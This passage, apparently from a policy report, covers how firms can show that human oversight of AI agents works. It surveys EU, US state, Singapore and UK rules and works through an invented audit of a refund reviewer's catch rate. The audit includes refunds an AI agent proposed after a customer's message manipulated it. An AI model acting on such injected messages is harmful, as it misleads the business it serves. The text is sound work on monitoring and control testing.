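### What current rules require

Lawmakers and supervisors increasingly expect companies to oversee their AI systems, but are much less specific about how a company should show that its oversight works.

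| Rule | When it applies | What it requires | Evidence that oversight works |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | Effectiveness is the aim, but the article specifies no test |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | A described process |
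| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | A described process |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027, audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits | Depends on what the auditor tests |
| Singapore, guidelines for financial institutions | In stages, from October 2027 and October 2028 | Apply controls, including human oversight, and review them regularly | A regular review |
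| UK, FCA paper on good practice | Published in October 2026 | Nothing new | Examples of meaningful oversight |

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The full text, which Langer, Lazar and Baum reprint, lists what overseers must be able to do, such as understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard its output and stop it. These abilities are close to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. A provider could meet much of this requirement without anyone measuring how many faulty outputs an overseer catches.

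Technical standards may settle whether that is enough. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU publishes these standards, a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. A provider could gain that presumption with an overseer who misses nearly everything if the standards require only items such as a training course and a stop button, but not if they require planted cases.

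European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason for amending the Act. The new dates will not move if the standards take longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the December 2027 date covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and the August 2028 date covers AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Refunds are not on either list, so the shop probably has no duty under Article 14. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

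Article 14 sets one numerical requirement, that at least two competent people separately confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control. Two people could follow this rule exactly and still make the same mistake, since the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues suggests that some pairs of faces are hard for almost everybody.

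Developers of general-purpose models can also sign an EU code of practice. Gomez and colleagues note that signatories have to document who is responsible for assessing their risk controls and report the results to the board. The code lets developers decide who does the assessment and how.

The three American state laws apply to large developers of advanced models, not to businesses that use them. California requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These reports are useful, but they include only failures that somebody noticed, so a developer whose monitor misses most harmful actions might report fewer incidents than one with an excellent monitor.

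Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers. These audits could produce direct evidence about oversight if the auditor plants harmful actions and counts how many the monitors stop. An auditor who only compares a developer's procedures with its published framework would learn whether the developer does what it promised.

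Singapore comes closest to dealing with compensating controls. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. Digital Policy Alert notes that they cover AI agents, and MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would help. According to Lianhe Zaobao's news report *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026), a bank should obtain sufficient assurance from outside suppliers of AI and apply compensating controls where that assurance falls short. If the bank still can't bring the risk down to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

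That is a sensible order of steps, but a bank must still decide how good the compensating control has to be and how long it may last. Under the guidelines, banks should also regularly review controls such as human oversight, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). A bank could do this with planted cases or with a yearly meeting. Basic policies are enough for minor uses such as proofreading emails, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026).

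MAS has also worked with banks and technology companies on a framework for AI agents. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), the framework defines who authorises an agent's actions, what triggers human oversight and what the system records at each decision. Such records would help an auditor time a stop drill or re-perform a review, but they would not contain the catch rate.

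The UK FCA's October 2026 paper consists of illustrative examples, including 20 short case studies, and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA warns that adding human review does not automatically reduce risk and can give firms false comfort, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that a firm that relies heavily on people stepping in to prevent bad outcomes should consider changing the AI system or how the firm uses it.

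The FCA also expects internal auditors to have enough expertise to challenge the use of AI and enough authority to intervene. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some of the firms the FCA looked at had no formal process for testing and approving AI uses, which left gaps in what an auditor could check. These gaps matter because agents are already common in finance. In an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The respondents may not represent the whole sector.

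### A specimen finding

No rule in the table would require the shop to test its reviewer, so the shop's owner has to ask for a test. Suppose she writes down three requirements before the test starts. The reviewer should stop at least 75% of each kind of improper refund and refuse no more than 25% of the look-alikes, and staff should be able to stop a runaway agent within 15 minutes. Twelve weeks later, the auditor gives her the following finding, whose results are invented for this example.

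| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Scope | Review of refunds above $200 by the shop's one reviewer, at her normal workload, 1 March to 21 May 2027 |
| Testers and access | An outside fraud specialist wrote the cases. The auditor scored them, with access to payments, order histories and login records |
| Harm tested | (a) Refunds for goods the customer never sent back. (b) Refunds the agent proposed because a customer's message manipulated it |
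| Cases | 60 improper refunds of each kind and 120 harmless look-alikes, at random times over 60 working days |
| Disguise | An experienced reviewer from another company tried to pick out the fakes among 40 claims, half of them planted, and classified 22 correctly |
| Catch rate | (a) 56 of 60, or 93% (95% interval 84% to 97%). (b) 46 of 60, or 77% (65% to 86%) |
| False alarms | 18 of 120 look-alikes, or 15% (10% to 22%) |
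| Stop time | 7, 9 and 14 minutes in three unannounced drills |
| Exclusions | Refunds of $200 or less, store credit, and returned parcels with the wrong contents |
| Conclusion | The reviewer meets the minimum for unreturned goods. The test does not show whether she meets it for manipulated refunds |
| Expiry | 21 November 2027, or earlier if the agent, the reviewer, the review screen or the workload changes significantly |

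The auditor deliberately leaves out an overall catch rate. The reviewer caught 102 of the 120 improper refunds, or 85%, but that figure depends on planting equal numbers of each kind. If three quarters of the shop's real improper refunds are for unreturned goods, the same results imply a catch rate of about 89%.

An audit needs to give the reason for each exclusion, because a reader who saw only a list might take them all for harmless gaps in the test. The auditor left out store credit because she ran out of time, so nobody knows how well the reviewer handles it. She left out parcels with the wrong contents because the reviewer has no record that would reveal them, so the owner should assume that the reviewer catches none of them.

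The expiry date is a matter of judgement. Gomez and colleagues report that companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year, but doubt that this is often enough where AI systems and staff change quickly. Six months is a cautious choice for a shop whose supplier may update the agent at any time.

By contrast, the shop's management used to write in its reports that "a human reviews all large refunds." That may well be true, but it would be just as true if the reviewer approved everything. The statement also doesn't define "large", and a reader could easily conclude that the review covers boxes of stones too.

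An insurer could use the finding to estimate losses, but could do little with that sentence. Customers attempt $156,000 in improper refunds each year. If three quarters of that is for unreturned goods and the rest comes from manipulated refunds, about $17,000 gets past the reviewer at the measured catch rates, or about $32,000 at the lower ends of both intervals. The insurer could then ask for a better estimate of the mix, or for a test of store credit.

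The auditor tested only one control, so she can't conclude that the shop's oversight of its agent is effective in general or that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Deciding what to do with the result

The owner now has to decide whether the agent may keep paying refunds. She can apply the rule below to each kind of harm separately.

| Result | Meaning | When to accept a compensating control | End date |
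|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to work | The whole interval is at or above the minimum | Not needed for this harm | When the finding expires |
| Shown to fail | The whole interval is below the minimum, or the overseer lacks the power or information to stop the harm | If tests show that it deals with the same harm well enough, counting on the overseer for no more than the lower end of her interval | A fixed date for the repair and a new test |
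| Not tested | No test, or an expired one | If tests show that it would be enough with no overseer at all | The date the test ends, or earlier if possible losses reach the accepted limit |

If oversight of an AI agent has failed or is untested, actions that could cause irreversible harm still need to be prevented, either by removing the agent's permission to take them or by using a tested block. A control that acts afterwards is not enough.

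The rule gives an untested overseer no credit, even though this may seem unfair to a reviewer who is probably better than nothing. If an organisation could treat untested oversight more leniently than oversight that failed, a manager who expected a bad result would have a reason never to test. Under this rule, a test can't make the organisation's position worse, because even a poor result earns the reviewer some credit.

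Suppose the shop's reviewer had caught only 30 of 60 refunds for unreturned goods. The interval for its catch rate would run from 38% to 62%, so the auditor would report that the control had failed. For simplicity, assume that all $156,000 of attempted fraud is of this kind and that the owner accepts a loss of $20,000 a year. If the reviewer were credited with a 38% catch rate, a clerk would have to match about 80% of approved refunds to returned parcels and recover the money wherever no parcel came back. If the reviewer were untested, the clerk would have to match about 87%, and in practice the clerk might as well match every refund in either case.

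The shop also needs evidence that the clerk's checks work. The auditor could add approved refunds without parcels to the clerk's list to see whether the clerk finds them. She should also check how much money the shop recovers, because customers who kept both the coat and the refund may not answer letters. If the shop recovers only half of what the clerk finds, even checking every refund would leave a loss of about $48,000 a year, well above the limit. In that case, the shop should hold each refund until the parcel arrives.

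The owner should base the end date on how long the repair and a new test will take. If the reviewer missed claims because the warehouse records open in a separate program, an engineer might connect the two programs in three weeks, and a new test would take another 12. The owner could then accept the parcel check for 15 weeks. If the reviewer fails the new test, the owner shouldn't simply extend the arrangement. She could make the parcel check the primary control, with its own regular tests, and give the reviewer other work.

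For an untested reviewer, the date depends on how long the test takes and how much the shop can lose in the meantime, as in the earlier example of a $5,000 daily cap for a trial of 30 working days. Someone who isn't responsible for the agent's sales or savings should approve any extension.

The specimen finding is inconclusive because the interval for the catch rate on manipulated refunds, 65% to 86%, includes the 75% minimum. Until the owner has a clearer answer, she should assume the reviewer catches only 65%, the lower end, and require a tested compensating control for the rest. Testing more cases may not help much, because if the true catch rate is close to the measured 77%, the auditor would need roughly 2,600 cases before the whole interval lay above 75%.

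Improving the review would be quicker. An engineer could show the customer's original message beside the agent's summary, so the reviewer can see the text that manipulated the agent. If the reviewer then caught 54 of 60 new cases, the interval would run from 80% to 95%, and the review would count as shown to work.

### Cost

Management may object that all this costs too much for a refund desk. The test in the specimen used 240 planted claims. Writing them took 120 hours, at half an hour each, and the reviewer spent 12 hours checking them, at three minutes each. At $50 an hour, the total is $6,600, not including the drills.

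Whether the test is worth its price depends on how bad the reviewer might be. With a 90% catch rate, the shop loses $15,600 a year to improper refunds. If she did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, it would lose about $135,000. A test that led the shop to fix the problem would save the difference, about $119,000 in the first year. The test would pay for itself if the chance of such a poor reviewer were above about 6%, and the experiment makes it hard to be confident that the chance is lower.

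The objection is stronger for small businesses. Langer, Lazar and Baum worry that without clear standards, companies too small to have a compliance department may hesitate to use AI at all. A shop with a twentieth of the refunds would have only $7,800 a year at stake and shouldn't spend $6,600 on a test. Instead, it could set a low cap or let the owner approve every refund. A payment provider that serves thousands of such shops could write one set of test cases for all of them.

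Testing can also be too frequent. Gomez and colleagues warn of "assurance fatigue" and note that frequent audits take staff away from safety work. They suggest reserving repeated audits for the highest-risk areas or the period after a serious incident. At the shop, that could mean a full test of large refunds twice a year and no such test of the $10 refunds.

### Optimising for the test

People who know a score matters will try to raise it. If the shop paid its reviewer a bonus for every planted refund she caught, she could earn more by refusing anything odd. The look-alikes would expose that. It is harder to notice a whole organisation preparing for the kinds of fraud in the test and neglecting the others, or a supplier adjusting its monitor to a published set of cases.

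The auditor can make this difficult by keeping some cases secret and adding new kinds every time. The FCA expects firms to report significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Near misses make good new cases because they come from real work. Independence also helps, because a fraud specialist who doesn't work for the refund manager has less reason to write easy claims.

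The auditor can also compare the test result with what happens afterwards. Suppose that over the next six months the reviewer refuses 140 real claims for goods that were never returned. If her catch rate is still 93%, she should have approved about ten more such claims. If warehouse records show 50 approved refunds without a parcel, her catch rate in real work was 140 out of 190, or 74%, and either the planted claims were too easy or her work has got worse since the test. This comparison works only for harm that leaves a trace, so the auditor can't use it for manipulated refunds that look legitimate afterwards.

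### False precision

A catch rate of 93% looks more exact than it is, because the interval doesn't allow for differences between the planted claims and real fraud. A reader may also remember the 93% and forget the exclusions.

Replacing the number with a word such as "adequate" would hide this uncertainty from readers without reducing it, and would leave them no way to ask what the auditor counted. It is better to keep the counts in the finding, because anyone can see that 56 of 60 is a small sample, and to base decisions on the lower end of the interval. The auditor should also avoid decimals, because with 60 cases a single miss moves the rate by almost two percentage points.

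The auditor should be most cautious about the stop times, because three drills are too few to show that staff can always stop the agent in time. The auditor can report only that staff stopped it within 15 minutes in all three drills. The owner should use the same words with customers.
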